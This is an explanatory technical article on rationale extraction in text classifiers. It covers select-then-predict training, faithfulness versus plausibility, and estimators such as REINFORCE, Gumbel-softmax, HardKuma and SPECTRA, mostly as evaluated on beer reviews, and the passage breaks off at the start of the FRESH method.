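# Rationale Extraction in Text Classifiers: How the Words Are Selected and Whether They Explain the Prediction

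## What a rationale is

Rationale extraction is a natural language processing (NLP) technique for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories or give them a score. The classifier returns its prediction along with a few words of the input, called the rationale, as the justification for it. Researchers turned to the technique because neural networks classify text accurately but it is hard to see how they do it, which is a problem when somebody has to act on the output. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) gave the example of medicine, where a person needs to be able to check the basis for a prediction that drives a treatment decision. Most later work builds on the design they proposed, and researchers are still refining it, as Dai and Goebel (2026) did for small neural networks in *Learn from A Rationalist*.

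An invented beer review reads "lovely amber colour , thin head , smells of wet cardboard ." Its writer rated the beer's appearance 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier for appearance ratings reads the review, outputs a high rating and selects "lovely amber colour". In the usual notation, the input x is a sequence of tokens (words and punctuation marks, 12 of them here), and the label y is the correct answer that comes with the text, here 0.8. The mask z has one entry per token, 1 if the token is selected and 0 if not.

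| x | lovely | amber | colour | , | thin | head | , | smells | of | wet | cardboard | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dai and Goebel apply the mask by multiplication. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. A mask value of 1 leaves the list unchanged, and a 0 turns every number in it to zero. The tokens that are kept form the rationale, and the tokens left out (", thin head , smells of wet cardboard .") form the complement. The selection rate is the share of the input the mask keeps, here 3 of 12 tokens, or 25%.

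Finding a good mask means searching a large number of candidates. A text of 12 tokens has 4,096 possible masks, 220 of which select exactly three tokens, and a 145-token review has more than 10^43.

### Where the marked words come from

Papers have used "rationale" for words marked by a person, words identified by analyzing a trained classifier, and words chosen by a model that learned to select them.

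In NLP, the word "rationale" first referred to text that people had highlighted. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that annotators label the class of a text and also highlight the phrases that influenced their decision, so that each labeled example would be more useful for training. The highlights were not meant to explain the classifier's predictions. One author did this for 1,800 movie reviews, highlighting about 8.5 phrases in each. The team then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with as wide a margin as possible) to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

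Zaidan and colleagues' study of the annotators gives reason for caution about treating human highlights as the correct answer. Two paid students worked through the same reviews, and one marked about 5 phrases per review while the other marked about 10. Of the first student's phrases, 70% overlapped with the second student's, but only 42% of the second student's phrases overlapped with the first's. In an earlier pilot, two of the authors disagreed about the class of some reviews, and four phrases that one marked as support for "positive" at least partly overlapped with phrases the other marked as support for "negative". In a test with the 1,800 movie reviews, cutting the author's highlighted phrases out of the training reviews made a classifier clearly worse, and Zaidan and colleagues inferred that the phrases often covered most of the usable evidence. But the phrases were not enough on their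 own, since a classifier trained only on them did worse still.

A post-hoc highlight comes from a separate procedure that scores each token's importance after an ordinary classifier has read the whole text and made its prediction. Gradient methods measure how far the output moves when the numbers representing a token change slightly. LIME, a widely used tool, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to its outputs. The typical way to turn scores into a mask, according to Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) in *REFER*, is to keep the k% of tokens with the highest scores. As a shortcut, some researchers use the network's attention weights as scores. These weights govern how much each token contributes to an internal summary. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) cite a series of studies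 against that practice. They think the likely reason it fails is that each token's representation already includes information from its neighbors by the time the network computes attention. Post-hoc tools are popular because they work on any classifier without retraining, but according to Dai and Goebel, nothing ensures that the highlighted words mattered to the prediction.

The select-then-predict design of Lei and colleagues uses two models. A selector reads the full review and outputs the mask, and a predictor receives only the selected words and outputs the rating. (Lei and colleagues call them the generator and the encoder; "extractor" is another common name for the selector.) The two models train together on texts and labels, without examples of which words to select, under an objective that rewards accurate predictions from short selections. If the mask leaves out "wet cardboard",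 the predictor cannot have used the phrase, because it never received it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion" and consider it the design's particular advantage over other methods.

Select-then-predict also differs from post-hoc highlighting because it starts without a finished classifier to explain. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe the aim as explaining the link between a text and its label, whichever model does the predicting. A rationale in this sense is partly a claim about beer reviews and partly a claim about the predictor, and one claim can be true while the other is false.

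Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue for the term "highlight" instead of "rationale", because "rationalization" attributes to the model a human intention that it may not have. Most papers on select-then-predict models still use the older term.

### What a rationale should satisfy

Lei and colleagues (2016) required the selected text to be short and sufficient for the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) set out the three conditions that the field now uses.

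A rationale is sufficient if it alone supports the prediction as well as the full text does. Given only "lovely amber colour", the predictor should output about 0.8. Formally, each label has the same probability given the rationale as it does given the full text.

A rationale is comprehensive if little useful evidence remains in its complement. In the beer review, "thin head" also describes the beer's appearance and counts against the beer, so a comprehensive rationale would arguably include those words, raising the selection rate to 5 of 12. Yu and colleagues require that somebody who sees only the complement be less certain of the label, by a fixed margin, than somebody who sees only the rationale. They added this condition largely to prevent the selector from signaling the label through punctuation or word position. DeYoung and colleagues define a rationale as sufficient but not necessarily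 comprehensive, and Zaidan and colleagues had earlier told their annotators that they need not mark everything.

Compactness covers length and continuity. The mask may contain at most a set number of 1s and may switch between 0 and 1 at most a set number of times. "Lovely amber colour" has three 1s and one switch. Selecting "lovely", "colour" and "head" also gives three 1s, but it takes five switches and is harder to read. Without a limit on length, selecting the whole review would always meet the other conditions, because the whole review is sufficient and leaves nothing in its complement.

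### Faithfulness and plausibility

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness concern how much the words reveal about the label, not whether a model used them or whether a reader finds them convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Researchers often measure plausibility by the overlap between a model's rationale and words that people marked.

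A rationale can be plausible to readers without being faithful to the model's prediction, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose an accident in its training data has led a classifier to give a high appearance rating to any review containing the word "thin", and a second model, trained on human highlights, marks "lovely amber colour" in the beer review. Readers would accept that explanation, but it has nothing to do with the prediction. Liu and colleagues give a real example of the reverse, which they say is cherry-picked. The review calls a beer murky, with a low head, yet the label for appearance is positive. A select-then-predict model correctly predicted "positive", and its entire rationale was a single full stop. The predictor received nothing else, so the rationale is faithful in the narrow sense that it shows exactly what the predictor worked from, but it is worthless as a reason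 for liking the look of a beer.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the more dangerous of the two failures. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but misstates what the model did. The judge cannot detect the error by inspecting the explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need it. Even a measured benefit to users is little evidence that an explanation is faithful. In a thought experiment from the same article, a system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model works.

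Agreement between a rationale and human-marked words shows that the rationale is plausible, as DeYoung and colleagues state, but does not show whether the model relied on those words. Researchers therefore test faithfulness in other ways, such as measuring how a prediction changes when the rationale is deleted. These tests are indirect, and no agreed standard exists. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected strictly faithful explanations to remain out of reach and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

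### The beer reviews

Most of the experiments on select-then-predict models use reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate beers. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected them for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, to work out which sentence of a review discusses which quality of the product. Stanford SNAP's page for the dataset lists 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers by 33,387 users, written between January 1998 and November 2011, with a median length of 126 words. Each review has separate star ratings for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. Lei and colleagues rescaled the stars to between 0 and 1, so 0.8 stands for four stars out of five.

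The data are attractive because the ratings are separate. A review that praises a beer's look and criticizes its smell has two different labels, and a good rationale for each should come from a different part of the text. However, the average correlation between aspects is 63.5%, and Lei and colleagues trained their rationale models on selected subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the correlation was weaker.

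To check the output, researchers need reviews in which somebody has marked the relevant text. McAuley and colleagues first asked crowd workers to label the sentences of 1,000 reviews by aspect, but the workers matched the researchers' labels only about 30% of the time, hardly better than chance. The team then hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. They labeled the same reviews independently, in about 40 hours, and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Lei and colleagues, who count 994 annotated reviews in the set, used it to test rationales.

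According to Liu and colleagues, nearly all research on rationale extraction has since used the beer data, though newcomers must ask the original authors for permission. Their version turns the ratings into two classes, positive and negative. Of the annotated test reviews for appearance, 923 are positive and 13 are negative, so a score on this set reveals almost nothing about how well a selector finds the reasons for a bad rating. On average, human annotators marked 18.5% of a review's text for appearance, 15.6% for aroma and 12.4% for palate.

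The two beer experts noted which aspect each sentence discusses, but did not mark the words that justify the rating. When Lei and colleagues compute precision, they count a selected word as correct if it lies in a sentence about the right aspect, so a full stop from the appearance sentence scores as well as "amber" does. A selector that picks "lovely amber colour" gets a perfect score under this rule, even if it picks those words for a purpose no reader would guess. No annotator can tell whether the selected words are the model's reason for its prediction.

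## Training a selector and a predictor from labels alone

In Lei and colleagues' method, the selector learns which words to pick only from a loss computed after the predictor has guessed the rating. For each beer review, the selector reads the whole text and gives every token a probability, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a mask. The predictor then rates the beer from the selected tokens, and the loss determines how the weights of both networks change.

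### From probabilities to a mask

The selector is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It processes the review in both directions, so the probability of selecting "lovely" can depend on "colour" two words later.

In the simpler version, independent selection, the program draws a 0 or a 1 for each token separately, using that token's own probability. The probability of a mask is the product of the probabilities of its entries. Suppose the selector gives "lovely" a probability of 0.9, "amber" and "colour" 0.8 each, and each of the other nine tokens 0.1. The mask that selects exactly "lovely amber colour" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.22. The mask that selects exactly "lovely", "thin" and "cardboard" comes up about once in 5,800 draws.

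Independent selection can separate words that belong together, because the result of one draw cannot influence another. If "amber" and "colour" each have a probability of 0.5, half of all masks will include one without the other. Lei and colleagues therefore also built a recurrent selector, which draws the mask from left to right and bases each word's probability partly on the earlier draws. It can give "amber" a probability of 0.5, then raise "colour" to nearly 1 if it has selected "amber" or lower it to nearly 0 if it has not. It can also avoid selecting a word again when the review repeats it. The extra layer is small, increasing the selector from 323,000 weights to 358,000.

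### The cost of a selection

The predictor is a recurrent network too, and its output is a rating between 0 and 1. For one review and one mask z, the cost is

cost(z) = (prediction − rating)² + λ1 × (number of selected words) + λ2 × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The researcher sets the penalty weights, λ1 and λ2, before training. The squared error favors sufficient rationales, and the penalties keep them short and continuous.

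Take λ1 = 0.01 and λ2 = 0.02, and recall that the beer's true appearance rating is 0.8. The predictions below are invented.

| Selected | Prediction | Squared error | Price of words | Price of switches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely amber colour" | 0.7 | 0.01 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.08 |
| "lovely", "thin", "cardboard" | 0.7 | 0.01 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.16 |
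| the whole review | 0.8 | 0 | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 | 0.14 |
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The phrase and the scattered words have the same length and lead to the same prediction, but the total loss is twice as high for the scattered words because each one starts and ends its own fragment. Selecting the whole review gives a perfect prediction, but the total loss is still higher than for the phrase.

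The table includes a switch at the first word if the mask selects it, as though an unselected word came before the review. Lei and colleagues' formula compares each entry of the mask with the one before it but does not define what comes before the first. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, start counting at the second word, and so do Liu and colleagues. By their count, "lovely amber colour" has one switch and a penalty of 0.06, and the scattered words have five switches and a penalty of 0.14. The scattered words still have the higher penalty, but the penalty for a phrase that opens a review is λ2 lower than for the same phrase in the middle. A phrase that runs to the last token gets the same reduction under either count.

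Selecting no words can give the lowest loss. If the predictor guessed 0.6 from an empty input, the empty mask would have a loss of only 0.04, lower than every other row. With these penalties, selecting "lovely amber colour" lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.07. Real reviews need far smaller penalties. The best network that Lei and colleagues trained on full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087, or a typical miss of about half a star. Selecting 19 words of a 145-word review at a penalty of 0.01 each would add 0.19 to the loss, more than twenty times that error. For the beer reviews, they set λ1 between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ2 at twice λ1. At the lowest of these settings, the word and switch penalties for "lovely amber colour" add up to 0.0014.

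### Averaging over masks

Because the mask is random, the same review can have a loss of 0.08 on one draw and 0.16 on the next. Training therefore minimizes the expected loss, the average over all possible masks weighted by the probability the selector assigns to each.

Training averages the costs of the masks, not their predictions. Suppose the correct output is 0.8 and the selector draws two masks equally often, with the predictor outputting 0.6 from one and 1.0 from the other. The average prediction is exactly right, but each mask has a squared error of 0.04, so the expected error is also 0.04. Each mask that the selector is likely to draw therefore has to support a good prediction by itself. Bastings and colleagues state the same fact in terms of probabilities, noting that the expected score that training maximizes is a lower bound on the log probability that the model as a whole assigns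 to the correct label.

An exact calculation would require running the predictor on every possible mask, which is infeasible for a review of ordinary length. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks for each review and average the results.

### Why sampling blocks ordinary gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the program calculates how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It calculates this by backpropagation, which works backward from the loss through each operation that produced it. Backpropagation requires each operation's output to change smoothly when its input changes slightly.

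The predictor is easy to train. Once the program has drawn a mask, the selected words are a fixed input, and the prediction changes smoothly with the predictor's weights. If a prediction of 0.7 is too low, for example, training adjusts the weights to raise it. The penalties for words and switches do not depend on the predictor, so they drop out of its gradient.

The random draw keeps the gradient from reaching the selector. To draw the mask entry for "lovely" with probability 0.9, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the word if the number is below 0.9. If the number is 0.35, raising the probability to 0.91 leaves the entry at 1 and the predictor receives the same words, so the slope is zero. At the one point where the entry jumps from 0 to 1, the slope does not exist. Any hard choice has this problem, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined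 elsewhere. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes it in models that pick a grammatical structure for a sentence partway through the network.

### The score-function gradient

Raising the probability of "lovely" changes how often each mask comes up, so the expected cost changes smoothly even though the cost of a single draw does not. The score-function method estimates this change from samples. Williams (1992) introduced it as REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, for networks with random units that learn from a reward. Here the reward is the negative of the cost. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the score-function method as one of three strategies for this general statistical problem.

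Here p(z) is the probability that the selector gives to mask z, J is the expected cost, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's weights. Each sum below runs over all possible masks.

1. The expected cost is J = Σ p(z) × cost(z).
2. Once a mask is fixed, its cost depends on the predictor and no longer on the selector. The selector's weights affect only p(z), so ∇J = Σ cost(z) × ∇p(z). Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because the terms have lost their weights p(z) and the sum is no longer an average over masks.
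3. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p(z) = ∇p(z) / p(z). Rearranged, this gives ∇p(z) = p(z) × ∇log p(z).
4. Substituting into step 2 gives ∇J = Σ p(z) × cost(z) × ∇log p(z). The weights p(z) are back, so the gradient is the average of cost(z) × ∇log p(z) over masks that the selector draws.

The program can therefore sample a few masks, multiply each one's loss by ∇log p(z), and average the results. The gradient ∇log p(z) is the direction in which to move the selector's weights to make the mask more probable. Gradient descent moves against the product, so it makes each sampled mask less probable, and it does so more strongly when the loss is higher. As Wu notes, the method treats the loss as a black box. It can be used without knowing how the loss depends on the words, but it learns less from each sample than a method that can differentiate through the loss.

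We can check the formula on an example with one undecided word. Suppose the selector always selects "lovely" and "colour", selects "amber" with probability 0.8, and selects no other words. Suppose also that the prediction is 0.7 with or without "amber". With "amber", the cost is 0.08. Without it, the rationale is one word shorter but has four switches, and the cost is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.11. The derivative of the expected cost with respect to the probability of "amber" is 0.08 − 0.11 = −0.03, so the selector should make "amber" more likely.

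The score-function estimate depends on whether the draw includes "amber". When it does, which happens with probability 0.8, the logarithm's slope is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the estimate is 0.08 × 1.25 = 0.10. When it does not, the slope is −1/0.2 = −5 and the estimate is 0.11 × (−5) = −0.55. The average is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.55 = −0.03, which equals the exact gradient.

The average is correct, but the single estimates are poor. Four draws out of five give an estimate with the wrong sign, which by itself would make "amber" less likely, and the standard deviation, 0.26, is almost nine times the size of the slope. The method is known for this high variance. A common remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the cost before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.09, the two estimates become −0.0125 and −0.10, which both have the right sign, and the average is still −0.03. Subtracting a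 constant never changes the average, because the slopes of the logarithm average to zero (0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0).

The noise gets worse as the text gets longer. Under independent selection, log p(z) is a sum with one term per word, and the update multiplies every term by the same total loss. If a mask selects both "amber" and "cardboard" and has a high loss, the update lowers the probability of both. The difference between a useful word and a useless one emerges only over many draws. Wu attributes the variance to the huge number of possible structures and to the lack of any feedback on the separate decisions. Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction as a possible improvement to their method, and later researchers mostly replaced REINFORCE with other estimators.

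Both networks also start untrained. The selector can learn which words are useful only from the predictor's results, and the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes on. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem. The learning curves that Lei and colleagues published for the smell rating show its effect. In the early passes through the training data, both kinds of selector picked words from the wrong sentences, and after a few more passes their precision rose sharply. The recurrent selector generally learned faster, though the two reached similar precision in the end.

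### Results on the beer reviews in 2016

Lei and colleagues trained a separate selector and predictor for each of three ratings (appearance, smell and palate), using reviews they had picked to make the ratings less correlated. They decided when to stop training based on the training objective's value on held-out reviews, without using the sentence labels.

They compared their selectors with two other ways of picking words. The attention model treats the words with the highest attention weights as its rationale. The support vector machine picks the single words and word pairs with the largest weights. To keep the comparison fair, all methods had to select about the same amount of text. Bastings and colleagues later reimplemented the method and got nearly the same results. The table gives the selection rate for each aspect, followed by each method's word precision in percent.

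| Aspect | Selection rate | Support vector machine | Attention model | Independent selector | Recurrent selector | Reimplementation by Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13% (recurrent selector: 14%) | 38.3 | 80.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| Smell | 7% | 21.6 | 88.4 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Palate | 7% | 24.9 | 65.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 80.5 |

Precision counts a selected word as correct if it is in a sentence about the right aspect. The human labels cover roughly 18% of the text for appearance, 16% for smell and 12% for palate, so picking words at random would score about the same percentages. The selectors score far higher, and they clearly beat the attention model on palate, the hardest of the three aspects. Letting each selection depend on earlier ones added at most 1.5 points, so most of the advantage over attention comes from training the selection directly.

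A precision figure means little without its selection rate. Liu and colleagues ran the same design in 2025 at three rates, and precision for palate fell from 68.6% with 9% of the words selected to 47.6% with 20% and 29.3% with 30%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because if only 12.4% of the text is about palate, a selector that picks 30% of the words cannot score above about 41%. High precision at a low rate also doesn't mean that the selector found everything relevant. In the run that selected 9%, the rationales contained about half of the words in the palate sentences.

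When Lei and colleagues trained a model on all the ratings together and varied the selection penalties, its error came close to that of the best full-text network with only a small part of each review selected. The full-text network was a strong baseline, since it used 260,000 reviews for training and development and had a lower error (0.0087) than a support vector machine that used all 1.58 million (0.0100).

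### Retrieving similar questions

Lei and colleagues also applied the method to a task without ratings. AskUbuntu is a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where many questions repeat earlier ones. For each new question, the model has to rank 20 candidates so that the similar ones come first. The selector picks words from the question's title and body, and the predictor turns those words into a vector that should be close to the vector for a similar question. The task has no sentence labels, so Lei and colleagues judged the rationales by how well retrieval works with them. They measured this with mean average precision, which is 100 if every similar question ranks above every dissimilar one.

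On the test questions, the full bodies scored 53.0 and the titles alone scored 60.0. The recurrent selector scored 54.6 when it selected 11.6% of the words and 55.6 when it selected 32.8%. Lei and colleagues highlight a score of 56.5, but it comes from the development questions, which they used to choose their settings. The independent selector scored at most 53.6 on the test questions, and the version that did best on the development questions scored slightly below the full bodies there.

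Selecting words thus worked slightly better than reading the noisy bodies. It compares less well with using titles, which make up only about 10% of a question's words. The selector could have picked the title every time, and that would probably have worked better on the test questions, although the best run and the titles tied at 56.5 on the development questions. Some of the selector's choices outside the title also look sensible. It often picked error messages, which rarely appear in titles and are useful for finding somebody with the same problem.

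### Later runs of the same design

Results in later papers are more mixed. Bastings and colleagues tried the REINFORCE version on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words selected, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that read every word. A single sentence has less repetition than a long beer review, so a selector can probably leave out less of it without hurting accuracy.

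Even on beer reviews, later setups do not always match the precision that Lei and colleagues reported in 2016. In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran the basic design with two classes instead of ratings and a different type of recurrent network. With about 10% of the words selected, its precision was 69.3% for appearance, 81.3% for aroma and 68.6% for palate. The paper also quotes earlier results in which both networks were versions of BERT, a larger and widely used pretrained language model, and precision was only 48.7%, 44.2% and 25.1%. The data and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison with Lei and colleagues, but a more capable network evidently does not guarantee more precise rationales.

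Prediction from short rationales, by contrast, now works well on some tasks. Dai and Goebel trained BERT networks as selector and predictor on IMDB film reviews, using a target length instead of a penalty per word and a different estimator instead of REINFORCE. Their predictor was correct on 91.2% of the reviews when given about 10% of the tokens, and the same network was correct on 91.4% when given the whole review. Smaller networks lost more accuracy, with the smallest dropping from 87.7% to 86.3%. On images, with about 15% of each picture selected, their smallest network dropped from 96.8% to 79.7%. They take this as a sign that the selector and predictor have more trouble learning from each other when both are weak.

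## Choosing a training method

A select-then-predict model makes a yes-or-no choice about each word, which blocks the ordinary gradient from reaching the selector. The selector therefore has to be trained another way. A builder can estimate the gradient from sampled masks, soften the choice so that it has a gradient, compute the selection as the solution of an optimization problem, or train the selector and predictor separately. These methods differ in accuracy, in how much tuning they need, and in how much their results can vary between runs of the same program.

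### Sampling masks

The score-function gradient that Lei and colleagues used is correct on average. The masks contain only 0s and 1s throughout training, so the predictor trains on the same kind of input it will get later. However, the gradient is noisy. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that its variance grows in proportion to the number of random choices.

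In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Lei and colleagues' model with BERT and tried 20 settings of the penalty weights. In many cases the selector picked either the whole document or nothing. They then trained the best setting five times, with different random seeds, on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, keeping 20% of the words. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Each new target length also required a new search for penalty weights.

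Subtracting a baseline, the usual way to reduce noise, did not reliably help. In *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021), adding a moving-average baseline raised the mean score from 0.76 to 0.78 on the Treebank but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.56 on hotel reviews.

### Softening the choice

Backpropagation can pass gradients to the selector if the program first draws random numbers from a source that does not depend on the selector, then uses a smooth formula to compute the mask from those numbers and the selector's output. This works because a small change in the selector's weights then changes the mask only slightly.

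Gumbel-softmax does this for a choice between categories, here "select" and "skip". For a word with selection probability p, the program draws two noise values, g₁ and g₀, each computed as −log(−log u) from a random u between 0 and 1. If it selected the word whenever log p + g₁ was larger than log(1 − p) + g₀, it would select it with probability exactly p. Jang and colleagues replace this hard comparison with a soft one:

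mask value = exp((log p + g₁)/τ) / [exp((log p + g₁)/τ) + exp((log(1 − p) + g₀)/τ)]

Lowering the temperature τ moves the soft mask value closer to 0 or 1. Suppose the selector gives "amber" a probability of 0.8, and the noise is 0.1 for selecting and 0.5 for skipping. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.12 for selecting and −1.11 for skipping, so a hard comparison would select the word. The soft mask value is 0.55 at a temperature of 5, 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1.

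High temperatures give smooth gradients, but the predictor learns from the whole review with every word partly masked. Low temperatures give nearly binary masks, but the gradient becomes noisy again because it is almost zero for most draws and very large for the rare near-ties. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1.

The "straight-through" version rounds the mask to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, but uses the slope of the unrounded value in the backward pass. The gradient is biased because it belongs to a different function from the one the program computed. According to Wu, straight-through methods work well in practice, though researchers are still trying to explain why. Jang and colleagues tested a network with binary units on predicting the bottom half of a handwritten digit from an image of the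 top half. Its loss was 72.0 with the score-function method, 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with the straight-through version. When the task was to generate whole digits, the straight-through version (111.5) barely improved on the score-function method (112.2), while plain Gumbel-softmax reached 105.0.

Bastings and colleagues wanted masks that could be exactly 0 or 1 and still pass a gradient. They started from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and called their modified version HardKuma. For each word the selector outputs two shape parameters, a and b, and the program then takes three steps:

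1. It draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
2. It stretches the result to run from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, for example t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. It clips the result, so that any t below 0 becomes 0 and any t above 1 becomes 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06, which the program clips to a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives t = 0.575, which it leaves unchanged, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08, which it clips to 1. Over many draws, about 16% of the mask values are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1, and the rest lie in between.

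When a value lies between 0 and 1, it changes smoothly with a and b, so ordinary backpropagation works. A clipped value has a slope of zero, so on that draw the selector learns nothing about that word from the prediction error. It still learns from the length penalty, because the probability of an exact 0 has a simple formula. The program can use it to calculate the expected number of selected words, and how that number changes with a and b, without sampling. After training, the program gives each word a 0, a 1 or an average in-between value, whichever outcome is most probable, so some words can reach the predictor at partial strength.

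On the beer reviews, HardKuma's precision was 98.1% for appearance with 13% of the words selected, 96.8% for smell with 7%, and 89.8% for palate with 7%. These scores were 3.3, 1.7 and 9.3 percentage points higher than those of Bastings and colleagues' own score-function version. On the five-class Treebank, with about 40% of the words selected, HardKuma's accuracy was 45.8%, which closed about 70% of the gap between the score-function version and a classifier that read all the words.

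Later comparisons disagree about HardKuma. Jain and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.60 when keeping 20% of each Treebank sentence, while Guerreiro and Martins measured 0.80 with a target of 20%. Tuning probably explains much of the gap. Jain and colleagues used the original default settings and cut every rationale to a fixed length. Guerreiro and Martins tuned the method carefully and found it critical to keep the original rule for choosing the final mask, but some of their runs still produced empty rationales.

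### Solving for the selection

A selector can also produce exact zeros without random draws. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, replaced the softmax function in an attention layer with sparsemax. Like softmax, sparsemax has an exact gradient and turns scores into weights that add up to 1, but it gives many words a weight of exactly 0. Their classifier was correct on 86.3% of Treebank sentences, about the same as with ordinary attention (86.2%) and better than the score-function model (82.0%) and HardKuma (84.1%). However, as with other attention weights, a word with zero weight may still have influenced the representations of its neighbors. The method also gives researchers no direct control over how many words are selected. When Guerreiro and Martins tested fusedmax, a variant that favors unbroken passages, it selected between 14% and 100% of the Treebank words, depending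 on the random seed.

SPECTRA, Guerreiro and Martins's method, adds that control. The selector scores each word, and the program then finds the mask that maximizes the sum of the selected words' scores and a bonus for each pair of selected neighbors, minus half the sum of the squared mask values. Mask values can be anything from 0 to 1, and their sum may not exceed a set budget.

An invented example without the neighbor bonus shows why the mask has a gradient with respect to the scores. Suppose the budget is 3 and the scores are 1.9 for "lovely", 1.2 for "amber", 1.3 for "colour", 0.7 for "thin", 0.3 for "head" and negative for every other word. The best mask gives "lovely" 1, "amber" 0.8, "colour" 0.9, "thin" 0.3 and "head" 0. If the score of "amber" rises to 1.5, its mask value rises to 1, while "colour" falls to 0.8 and "thin" to 0.2. Without the squared term, the best mask would select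 the three highest-scoring words, so a small change in the scores would leave it unchanged and the gradient would be zero.

The program solves the full problem by dynamic programming. It moves through the text while tracking how much of the budget it has used, so the running time grows with the text length times the budget.

Guerreiro and Martins trained each method with five random seeds. The target rationale length was 20% for the Treebank, 15% for hotel reviews and 10% for beer reviews. They trained HardKuma toward the target length, and shortened the rationales from the score-function and Gumbel-softmax models afterward by keeping only the highest-scoring words. Sparsemax had no length limit. The table gives mean macro-F1 on the Treebank and hotel reviews and mean F1 overlap with human-marked text on beer reviews, with the range over seeds in parentheses.

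| Method | Treebank | Hotel reviews | Overlap on beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

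SPECTRA's main advantage is consistency, as its accuracy is only close to that of HardKuma and sparsemax. The overlap scores somewhat favor SPECTRA because it rewards unbroken passages, and people marked whole sentences in the beer reviews. When Guerreiro and Martins limited the sampled models to one passage, overlap rose to 0.35 for the score-function method and 0.42 for Gumbel-softmax, still well below SPECTRA's 0.61. On hotel reviews, HardKuma's overlap was higher than SPECTRA's (0.52 against 0.37).

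### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid the blocked gradient by never training the selector on the predictor's loss. Their method, FRESH, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
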